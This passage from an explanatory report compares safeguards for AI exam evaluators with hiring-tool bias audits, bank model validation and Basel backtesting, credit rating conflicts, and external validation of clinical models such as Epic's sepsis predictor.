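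The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who advance, and the impact ratio is

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group.

In the city's example, a tool advances 215 of 412 white men, or 52.2%, the highest rate for any combination of sex and race. It advances 95 of 226 Black men, or 42.0%. Dividing the second rate by the first, before rounding, gives Black men an impact ratio of 0.81. Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.30, though anti-discrimination law still applies.

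Even simple ratios need checking. In the city's example, the table by race lists 408 Hispanic applicants, with 204 selected, but the table that also splits them by sex adds up to 395, with 172 selected. The impact ratio is 0.97 using the first figures and 0.84 using the second.

In a small group, a single decision can change the impact ratio substantially. In the example, the tool selects seven of the 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. The rules let auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids reporting noise but means that some groups may never get a ratio.

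### What the impact ratio leaves out

An impact ratio doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody has to establish who was qualified to calculate it. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1 for every large group, while even a perfect evaluator can have a low ratio if one group has a smaller share of qualified applicants. In the earlier comparison, where 20% of each group should fail, the example exam's evaluator passes 58% of candidates who trained abroad and 74% of the rest, a ratio of 0.78. Only the blind marking shows that this gap comes from the evaluator's errors. New York's audit wouldn't include this ratio, because it covers sex, race and ethnicity but not place of training, age or disability.

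For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group scoring above the overall median. Employers often interview far fewer than half of their applicants. Suppose a tool scores equal numbers of men and women, and half of each group score above the median, but 15% of the men and only 5% of the women are in the top tenth. The published impact ratio would be 1.00, but the impact ratio for interviews would be 0.33 if an employer interviewed only the top tenth.

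Missing data can make the ratio almost meaningless. Gerchick and colleagues give an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.80. Another 20 applicants didn't state their sex. If they were all women, the women's rate would be 33% (40 / 120) if none of them advanced and 50% (60 / 120) if they all did. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.00, assuming the men's rate stays the same.

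Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the 116 audits they could find between July 2023 and November 2024. Of these, 83% lacked sex or race data for some applicants. In the worst case, where all the applicants with missing data belonged to a single group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80. That is unlikely. If those applicants resembled the others, the figure would be 28%, which is still high.

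Readers often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it, because employers can rely on data pooled from several companies, which may set different cut-offs. Auditors can use test data if there isn't enough real data, and in some audits the test data consisted of scores from a random number generator, which contain no information about how the tool treats anyone. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. With so many small groups, some low ratios would appear by chance, so that figure alone doesn't show that half the tools discriminate.

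### What the State Comptroller found

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. As a result, a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer has broken the law, a situation that gives *Null Compliance* (2024) its title. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although nearly all these companies use software to track applicants.

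In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible agency. That agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The agency hadn't used its own formal procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

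The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm sells bias audits, so it gains from stricter enforcement.) The agency accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full, but it refused to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to find out why it gets so few complaints. This seems a serious mistake, because rejected applicants can't easily tell that a tool rejected them, let alone that its audit used the wrong data, so a small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers are obeying the law. The agency could learn more by picking 50 large employers at random each year and asking which tools they use.

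### Rules in Europe and other American states

The EU will rely mostly on providers to assess themselves. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which means checking the system against the AI Act's requirements. For exam marking, hiring and credit, the provider reviews its own quality controls and technical documents, then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. An outside body takes part mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The assessment covers far more than New York's audit, including accuracy, data quality and human oversight, but the person checking the work may be a colleague of the person who did it. Regulators can inspect the documents later. The assessment requirement is among those postponed until December 2027.

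California also leaves most of the checking to the companies. Its employment regulations, in force since October 2025, ban discrimination through automated systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. They don't require a bias audit, but if an applicant sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias and how well. This gives a reason to test to employers who may otherwise prefer not to know because they fear lawsuits. Separate privacy regulations cover businesses that use automated technology for important decisions in areas such as employment, lending and education. From January 2027, these businesses must, among other duties, tell people beforehand and, in many cases, let them opt out or appeal to a human.

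Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, went further by requiring developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and most deployers to assess their systems' impact every year. But legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 while they argued about rewriting it, so a deployer should check which text and date now apply. In Illinois, amendments in force since January 2026 require employers to notify people about AI in employment decisions and forbid discriminatory uses (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). None of these state rules requires an outside auditor to re-mark a random sample of cases.

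### When a vendor can be liable

The court case against Workday could make vendors pay for some of the losses that applicants now bear when screening tools make errors. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through companies that used Workday's screening platform. All of them rejected him, often within minutes (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). In February 2023, he sued Workday instead of the employers.

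American employment law mostly applies to employers, so Mobley had to explain why it should cover a software company. The court rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates for employers. But the court accepted that Workday could plausibly be the employers' agent, since they may have delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). The ruling let the case continue but did not find that Workday's tools discriminate.

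In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age discrimination claim, as Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* notes. The claim could be very large. Workday said in its filings that its system had handled about 1.1 billion rejected applications in the period concerned, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. This figure counts applications, not people, and includes rejections that had nothing to do with AI.

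Freeman Mathis & Gary report that in June 2026 the court also let disability claims proceed on the theory that the software may use signs such as employment gaps, which can result from illness. New York's bias audit would not detect this. Workday's defences could still succeed. It has argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over a practice merely because it has an unequal effect, and two federal appeals courts have read the law that way in other cases, according to HR Dive. In the November filings mentioned earlier, Workday also opposed letting the applicants sue as a class.

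If the agent theory holds, a vendor can't avoid responsibility just by saying that its customers make the decisions. It would then have a financial reason to find errors before an applicant does. Liability can also make companies more secretive, because an audit that finds discrimination becomes evidence against them. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having lawyers review their existing bias audits under legal privilege, which generally lets a client keep such advice out of court. This may help an employer fix its tools, but the public learns nothing from it. To avoid relying on lawsuits or the vendor's goodwill, an exam board can write into the contract a right to audit access, a right to publish the results, and a refund if the error rate exceeds an agreed limit.

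## How safeguards for bank models and credit ratings compare

Large banks had to set up independent checks on their models years before most exam boards used AI. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, price securities and estimate how much they could lose on a bad day. The traders or managers who rely on a model often gain when its answer is favourable. Credit rating agencies have a stronger conflict of interest, because the companies whose securities they grade usually pay their fees.

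### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, published joint guidance on model risk. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the Fed's reference number. Model risk is the harm that can follow when people act on a wrong output, or use a sound output for something the model wasn't built to do.

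Under SR 11-7, a bank kept an inventory of the models it was using, developing or had recently retired. Nobody can validate a model they don't know about. An exam board's inventory would have to include both the evaluator it bought and the prompt a staff member wrote last month to sort appeals. It would also show which tools run on the same vendor's language model and could therefore go wrong together. Banks also had to consider such shared weaknesses.

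Banks generally had their models validated by people who hadn't built them and had no stake in their approval. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the three parts of validation as conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. To check conceptual soundness, a validator might ask whether a credit model built on data from salaried borrowers also works for the self-employed. Outcomes analysis compares forecasts with later events, so if the model gave each borrower in a group a 3% chance of default, about 3% of the group should default. Monitoring repeats such checks as customers and markets change.

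Banks also examined overrides, cases where staff set aside a model's answer. If overrides were frequent, or consistently did better than the model, the model probably needed revision.

SR 11-7 called the underlying principle "effective challenge", meaning critical review by independent people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. An exam board needs this too. According to Orrick, the regulators thought effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. An exam board's validator lacks the right incentives if her bonus depends on launching the evaluator on time. A statistician from outside the board may have the right incentives and competence but lack the influence to delay the launch.

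JPMorgan Chase had a separate model review team in 2012, when its Chief Investment Office lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives in the "London Whale" case. That January, the office was over its risk limit and wanted approval for a new model that one of its staff had built. The new model roughly halved the reported risk. The bank's investigation found that staff were copying data between spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula divided a change in rates by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. Since the sum is twice the average, this halved the result and understated the market's volatility. The investigators also found signs that the review team had hurried under pressure from the office. Although the team was formally separate, it seems to have lacked the influence to make the office wait.

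### The 2026 replacement

In April 2026, the OCC, the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance, which the Fed calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. Banks had complained that examiners applied the old guidance more rigidly than its drafters intended, especially at small banks. Orrick describes most of the main changes listed below.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
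|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | Over $1 billion in assets | Over $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods in general | Only complex ones, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
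| Outcomes analysis | Detailed advice on backtesting, benchmarks and overrides | General principles |

The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI, which can also take actions, such as moving money. It still covers a conventional statistical credit score but not an LLM judge that reads loan applications, even if both recommend the same decision. Regulators excluded these systems because they are new and changing quickly, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The same bulletin withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

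A separate team doesn't guarantee a rigorous review, as the regulators say and JPMorgan's case shows. But an outsider can check who a validator reports to in a few minutes, while judging how rigorous the validator was means redoing much of the work. A licensing board would be wise to keep the older, stricter rule, because fewer outsiders oversee it than oversee a bank.

SR 26-2 isn't binding, and examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. SR 11-7 was also called guidance, but the American Banker opinion piece *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says that Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, concluded it was a rule. The piece supports removing guidance that was written for predictable statistical models and had slowed the careful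 use of language models, but criticises the regulators for not replacing it.

The regulators said in April that they would "in the near future" publish a request for information on how banks use AI, including the excluded kinds. More than seven months later, they do not seem to have published it.

In August 2026, the OCC and the FDIC made it harder for examiners to criticise banks in general. Their new standards for warnings and enforcement are meant to focus examiners on material financial risks instead of process and documentation (Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*). The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked the agencies to drop the policy, arguing that it could obstruct oversight of risks from AI (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). A model that wrongly refuses 1,000 good borrowers may cost a large bank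 too little to count as a material financial risk, so those applicants depend on consumer and discrimination law. Examiners would also struggle to find such a fault without documentation such as inventories and validation reports.

### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a guide for its examiners. The guide covers the AI that banks already use. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for artificial intelligence, including its future potential, and comes from a recent executive order. The guide mostly concerns generative and agentic systems, including their use in credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service.

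The main principle of the OCC's supervisory framework is that controls should get stricter as the possible consequences of failure increase, however simple or advanced the technology. The OCC's example is a basic rule-following agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the factors a bank might consider in classifying a use include how serious the decision is, whether anyone can reverse it, how much the system does on its own, and how well people can explain its output.

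Sorting AI uses by consequence would suit an exam board. If the board used the same language model to decide licences and to suggest which examiners need retraining, this method would put the licensing decisions in a much higher tier, while sorting by technology would put both uses in the same tier.

The framework describes two kinds of human control. A person "in the loop" reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, while a person "on the loop" watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. Examiners who approve each of the evaluator's verdicts would be in the loop, but they would probably miss more errors than examiners who mark blind, as in the earlier comparison of review designs. A bank or board that classifies its oversight this way should therefore also record whether reviewers form their own judgement before seeing the output, and how many planted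 errors they catch.

Two other ideas in Morrison Foerster's summary apply well outside banking. Validation may need to change for systems that give different answers to the same input, or that a vendor updates continuously. Monitoring may have to cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm, which might help a board catch a fault like the one that gave good essays zero in Massachusetts.

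The OCC is less demanding than SR 11-7 was about risks that several systems share. It tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, and it doesn't ask banks to add up their AI risk across uses. This avoids duplicate paperwork, since an AI system that makes bad loans creates ordinary credit risk. But if a bank's lending, fraud and complaints systems all depend on one language model, a faulty update could affect all three at once, and three separate risk reports might not show the connection.

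The OCC's framework sets no requirements for banks, and the agency doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it (Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026)). An OCC rule prevents examiners from formally criticizing a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, though they can cite guidance as an example of sound practice. Even so, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that banks usually follow such documents closely. Banks deal with their examiners year after year, and most exam boards have no supervisor with that much influence.

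Other bank supervisors are taking similar steps. By June, regulators had already begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, received their own set of questions, document requests and risk tiers in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

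### The Basel backtest

The clearest test in bank supervision is for models that estimate trading losses. Each day, such a model estimates the bank's value at risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. If the next day's loss is larger than the estimate, it counts as an exception. Since 1996, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulators, has had banks count their exceptions over 250 trading days (about a year). A correct model should produce an average of 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions in that time.

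A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone and faces no penalty. A bank with five to nine is in the yellow zone, where its capital requirement for trading risk rises with the count. A bank with ten or more is in the red zone, where supervisors presume that the model is faulty. Under the 1996 rules, a bank had to hold capital of at least three times the model's figure. That multiplier rose to 3.4 at five exceptions and 4 at ten, so a bank in the red zone needed a third more capital than one in the green zone. The committee's newer standard starts from a multiplier of 1.5 but raises it by the same proportions.

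If each day has the same chance *q* of an exception, and the days are independent, the probability of exactly *k* exceptions is

P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × *q*ᵏ × (1 − *q*)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. Adding up the probabilities for zero to four exceptions gives the chance of landing in the green zone.

| True chance of an exception each day | Average exceptions a year | Green | Yellow | Red |
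|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% (as stated) | 2.5 | 89% | 11% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 5 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 4% | 10 | 3% | 43% | 54% |

A model that fails twice as often as the bank states therefore has a 44% chance of passing without penalty. Regulators could lower the green limit, but that would penalize more sound models, which already have an 11% chance of a penalty. A longer observation period separates sound models from bad ones much better. Over 1,000 days, a limit of 15 exceptions would wrongly flag a sound model about 5% of the time and pass the bad one about 15% of the time. But 1,000 trading days take four years, and by then the bank may have changed the model.

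An exam board can collect more evidence by having more scripts marked, while a bank has to wait for more days to pass. Suppose a vendor promises that an evaluator much better than the one in the example exam wrongly fails only 1% of qualified candidates, but the true figure is 2%. If examiners blind-mark the scripts of 250 qualified candidates, the board has the same 44% chance of missing the problem as the bank. To include 1,000 qualified candidates, examiners would have to mark about 1,250 scripts, which would take 250 hours at 12 minutes each and could be done before the board releases the results.

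Counting exceptions has other weaknesses. A loss one dollar over the limit counts as much as one that ruins the bank. Exceptions also tend to cluster, because turbulent markets often stay turbulent the next day, so the independence assumed in the table doesn't hold exactly. The Basel Committee has since based the capital calculation on the average size of the worst losses, although the backtest still counts exceptions.

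The penalty also applies only to banks with too many exceptions. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) found two exceptions at the six largest Canadian banks over 7,354 trading days in total, where a correct 99% model would have had about 74. The banks' limits were far too cautious, yet each bank would have been comfortably in the green zone. An overcautious bank loses money by holding capital it doesn't need, so it has some reason to correct its model eventually. If an exam board penalised its vendor only for wrongful passes, the vendor could respond by failing more people, which would harm qualified candidates rather than the vendor, so the board has to count wrongful fails as well.

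### Ratings that issuers paid for

A rating agency is more like an exam board than a bank is, because it sells grades that other people rely on. Before 2008, banks bought thousands of mortgages, pooled them and sold the right to the repayments in slices. The lower slices absorbed losses first, which protected the top slice and let it get the highest rating, AAA. Investors paid the most for AAA securities, so the bank arranging the deal wanted the top slice to be as large as possible. The bank chose which agency to hire, and it could often run the agency's model itself and adjust the pool until the deal just passed.

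Suppose a pool contains $100 million of mortgages, and the agency's model supports an AAA slice of $70 million. The lower slices then absorb the first $30 million of losses. If the agency allows an AAA slice of $80 million instead, the lower slices absorb only the first $20 million. If the mortgages lose $25 million, AAA investors would lose nothing with the $70 million slice, but $5 million, about 6% of their money, with the $80 million slice.

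In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) looked for such adjustments in 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a pool of debts sold in slices, and many CDOs held the riskier slices of mortgage deals. A leading agency frequently allowed a larger AAA slice than its main model supported, and the adjustments were largest where the model supported the smallest AAA slices. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the CDOs with AAA ratings met only the agency's own default standard for AA, the next rating down.

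The deals with the largest adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. An analyst can legitimately adjust a model's output to account for something the model leaves out, but if that explained these adjustments, the deals should have held up at least as well as others with the same rating. Griffin and Tang's evidence doesn't prove that any analyst meant to please a client, but it is what one would expect if analysts knew roughly how large an AAA slice the client needed. In 2008, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also reported that agencies had departed from their models without always recording why.

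*MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) finds that ratings contained useful information, since agencies gave riskier mortgage pools smaller highly rated slices. But rating standards loosened between early 2005 and mid-2007, and deals with many poorly documented loans did worse than their ratings implied. The agencies could rank deals reasonably well and still grade nearly all of them too generously. The conflict of interest probably wasn't the only cause, because the models relied heavily on data from years when house prices had risen, and those data included no national fall. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

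A rating agency can also find an error and choose not to correct the ratings it affected. In early 2007, staff at Moody's discovered that a coding mistake had raised the model's output for some complex debt securities by 1.5 to 3.5 rating steps. The SEC reported in 2010 that a rating committee in Europe decided not to downgrade the securities, partly out of concern for the firm's reputation. An exam board that discovers a fault after sending out results will face the same pressure, so people who had no part in choosing the evaluator should decide whether to re-mark.

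### Reforms after 2008

American reforms dealt with conduct inside the rating agencies, disclosure and legal liability. The SEC barred agencies from rating securities whose structure they had advised on, and later kept sales staff out of rating decisions. Agencies must publish how their past ratings performed, and the SEC examines each agency every year. When an analyst leaves to work for an issuer, the agency must check whether the job prospect influenced the analyst's earlier ratings. Arrangers of complex securities must also make their data available to agencies they didn't hire, so that those agencies can publish their own ratings. They seem to have done this rarely, presumably because nobody pays them to.

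A 2010 law exposed rating agencies to lawsuits as experts if issuers quoted their ratings in certain sale documents. The agencies refused to let issuers quote them, which unexpectedly threatened to halt sales of securities whose documents had to include ratings. The SEC responded by letting issuers leave the ratings out. The agencies did face penalties for some of their earlier conduct. Standard & Poor's paid about $1.4 billion to settle government claims in 2015, and Moody's paid $864 million in 2017.

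Issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities. The US Senate voted in 2010 for a board that would assign an agency to each complex security, but the final law only ordered a study, and the SEC never set up such a system. In Europe, issuers of some repackaged securities must change agencies after four years, which limits how long an issuer can reward an agency for generous ratings.

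Evidence from outside finance suggests assignment can work. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had chosen and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team check some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much assignment alone achieved.

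### What an exam board can borrow

An exam board can copy the inventory, the separate validators and the records of overrides almost unchanged. Backtesting is harder to copy because it depends on who is harmed by an error and how soon anyone notices it.

| | Trading-loss model | Credit rating | Exam evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays if it is too lenient | Mainly the bank | Investors | Clients or patients |
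| Who pays if it is too strict | The bank, in unnecessary capital | The issuer, in higher interest | The failed candidate |
| When an error shows | Usually the next day | Often years later | When somebody re-marks the script |

A bank sees its trading losses every day and pays for them itself, so it wants to know when its trading model is failing, even if it has no interest in good statistics. An exam board loses little when it wrongly fails a student and may never notice the mistake. As described earlier, banks don't learn whether the loan applicants they refused would have repaid, so supervisors' success with trading models is weak evidence of how well banks detect wrongful refusals.

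When schools can choose their exam board, the boards have the same conflict of interest as rating agencies. A school that wants good results may prefer a lenient board, and the boards want the school's fees. A board that runs the only exam for a licence doesn't have to compete, but it still saves money by using less human marking. Regulators would therefore need to watch for grade inflation where boards compete and for neglected checks where one board has a monopoly.

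A board can create some of the missing incentive by writing its own version of the Basel zones into the vendor's contract. Suppose examiners blind-mark 400 random scripts from the example exam, where an error rate of 14% would produce 56 errors on average. The contract might set these zones:

- Up to 67 errors: no penalty.
- From 68 to 76 errors: the vendor pays for examiners to blind-mark another 400 scripts.
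- 77 or more errors: the vendor pays for examiners to mark all the scripts that the evaluator passed, on top of the fails that the board already has them re-mark.

At the earlier price of £8 a script, marking about 7,000 passes would cost the vendor £56,000. If the error rate stays at 14%, the vendor has about a 5% chance of any penalty. If it rises to 22%, the vendor has about a 92% chance of the largest penalty. If it rises to 18%, the vendor has about a 28% chance of avoiding any penalty, so small increases would still often go unpenalised, as they do under the Basel rules. The board could add a separate limit for wrongful fails, to stop the vendor from meeting the total by making the evaluator stricter. The board should also draw the scripts and choose the examiners itself, because a vendor that picked its own examiners would be in the same position as an issuer picking its own rating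 agency.

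## How safeguards for clinical risk models and forensic DNA software compare

Medical researchers use the term external validation for testing a model on cases its developers neither used nor chose. An exam board does the same when it draws its own scripts and picks its own examiners. In medicine, the cases are usually patients from another hospital or a later period. Hospitals differ in whom they admit, which tests they order and how they record a diagnosis, so a model that works well in one may work poorly in another.

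Researchers check a clinical risk model's discrimination, which is how well it ranks patients by risk, and its calibration, which is how closely its stated risks match how often the outcome occurs. The AUROC measures only discrimination. Halving every stated risk would leave the AUROC unchanged because the ranking would stay the same, but a hospital that treats everyone above 15% would then miss patients whose real risk is between 15% and 30%.

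### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies record software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In Epic's own tests, the model's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The study counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert.

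| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's specificity was 83%, close to that of the example exam's evaluator, but it identified only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Of the 843 sepsis patients it identified, the 183 who hadn't received antibiotics promptly were those an alert could have helped most.

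Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the gap on how Epic had defined sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and ignored alerts that came after a doctor had acted. Other hospitals had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an AUROC of 0.65.

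A later test on 77,000 patients, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model's accuracy depended heavily on when it scored them. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted all its scores. This fell to 62% for scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than guessing, for scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The scores seem to have reflected doctors' existing suspicions, through the tests and treatments they had already ordered.

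Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in August 2022. It adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. It also changed the statistical method and let hospitals tune the model to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. The new version's AUROC was only slightly lower for scores produced before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

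False alarms remain a problem. When the researchers set each hospital system's threshold to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so one hospital can't safely copy another's. The model also catches less than 60% of all sepsis cases, because the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour, when the new version can't give a reliable score without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so the model caught only about 42% of the total.

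Measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers count patients or individual scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that the new version had an AUROC of 0.86 per hospital stay but 0.62 per score. Counting by stay treats many alerts about one patient as a single result, but nurses have to deal with each alert, and about 24 of every 25 alerts were false.

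A model can stay in use after a poor result is published. According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

Sepsis alerts prompt doctors to treat patients early, which can make the model look less accurate in the records researchers later use to test it. This distortion grows as treatment prevents more cases. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. If treatment prevents half of those cases, only 20 flagged patients develop sepsis, and the model appears to be right 20% of the time instead of 40%.

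A model's alerts can also make it seem more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if there were signs of organ failure and doctors had both ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert might prompt doctors to do both for a patient whose kidneys are failing for another reason, and the false alarm would then count as a correct prediction. If this happened with 15 of the 60 false alarms in the example, and treatment prevented no cases, 55% of the alerts would appear correct. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which is reassuring, although a fall in cases due to prevention could have offset a rise due to wrong labels.

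Retraining a model on such records can be dangerous. In a 1990s project, a model trained on hospital records predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. They did die less often, because hospitals gave them intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept them alive.

A silent trial avoids these distortions. The model scores live patients, but staff don't see the scores, so the scores can't affect treatment. Wong, Currey and colleagues wanted to test both versions this way, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. The best time for a silent trial is therefore before anyone relies on the model.

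An exam board can test an AI evaluator by having it mark a whole sitting while examiners decide the results. This is easier than testing a clinical risk model in a hospital, because a fail doesn't change what the candidate wrote, whereas treatment prompted by a risk score can change the outcome the model predicted. Testing is also harder for employers. If managers give the best training to the recruits who scored highest, the scores will seem to predict success even if they measured nothing useful.

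Medicine also has rules for describing and judging such tests. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024, lists what researchers should report about a prediction model, including where the patients came from and how the researchers defined the outcome. PROBAST+AI, from 2025, helps readers decide how far to trust a study. It has 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how researchers tested it, covering the patients and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. PROBAST reviewers have long asked whether the outcome's definition includes any of the predictors. That question would have raised a warning about Epic's first model, which used antibiotics as a predictor. A study can follow TRIPOD+AI fully and still describe a poor model, so a board that asks a vendor for such a report also needs someone competent to judge it.

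### Getting changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including some software, before companies can sell them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that this system is designed for devices that stay largely unchanged, and that a company generally has to apply again to change one. The system is poorly suited to a model that its maker wants to retrain every year.

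A predetermined change control plan lets a company get specific changes to a device approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts: a description of each planned change, the methods for developing and testing it and the results that would count as a pass, and an assessment of the risks and benefits. The 2025 edition keeps the same approach. If the company departs from an approved plan, it will probably need a new application, and selling the changed device without one can be illegal.

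In one FDA example, software sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan lets the company retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original version's. If the retrained model passes the planned test, the company can release it without a new application. But if the model also turns out to predict instability before it begins, the company must apply again before advertising this, because the plan included no test of it. In another example, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard in the test, so it also needs a new application.

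Comparing each update with the original version reveals losses that build up over several updates. If each update could lose one percentage point of sensitivity relative to the previous version, ten updates could lower sensitivity by ten points without failing a test. The FDA also asks how the company will keep improvements in sensitivity from reducing specificity too much, and whether it can return to an earlier version.

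A plan like this would suit an exam board that retrains its evaluator. In Texas, it could have specified in advance which sample would be used to judge whether the retrained engine met the state's limit on that tenth-grade question. But there is little experience to learn from. Most makers of AI devices don't use these plans, according to research reported by Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

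### LLM judges in medicine and the 15% trigger

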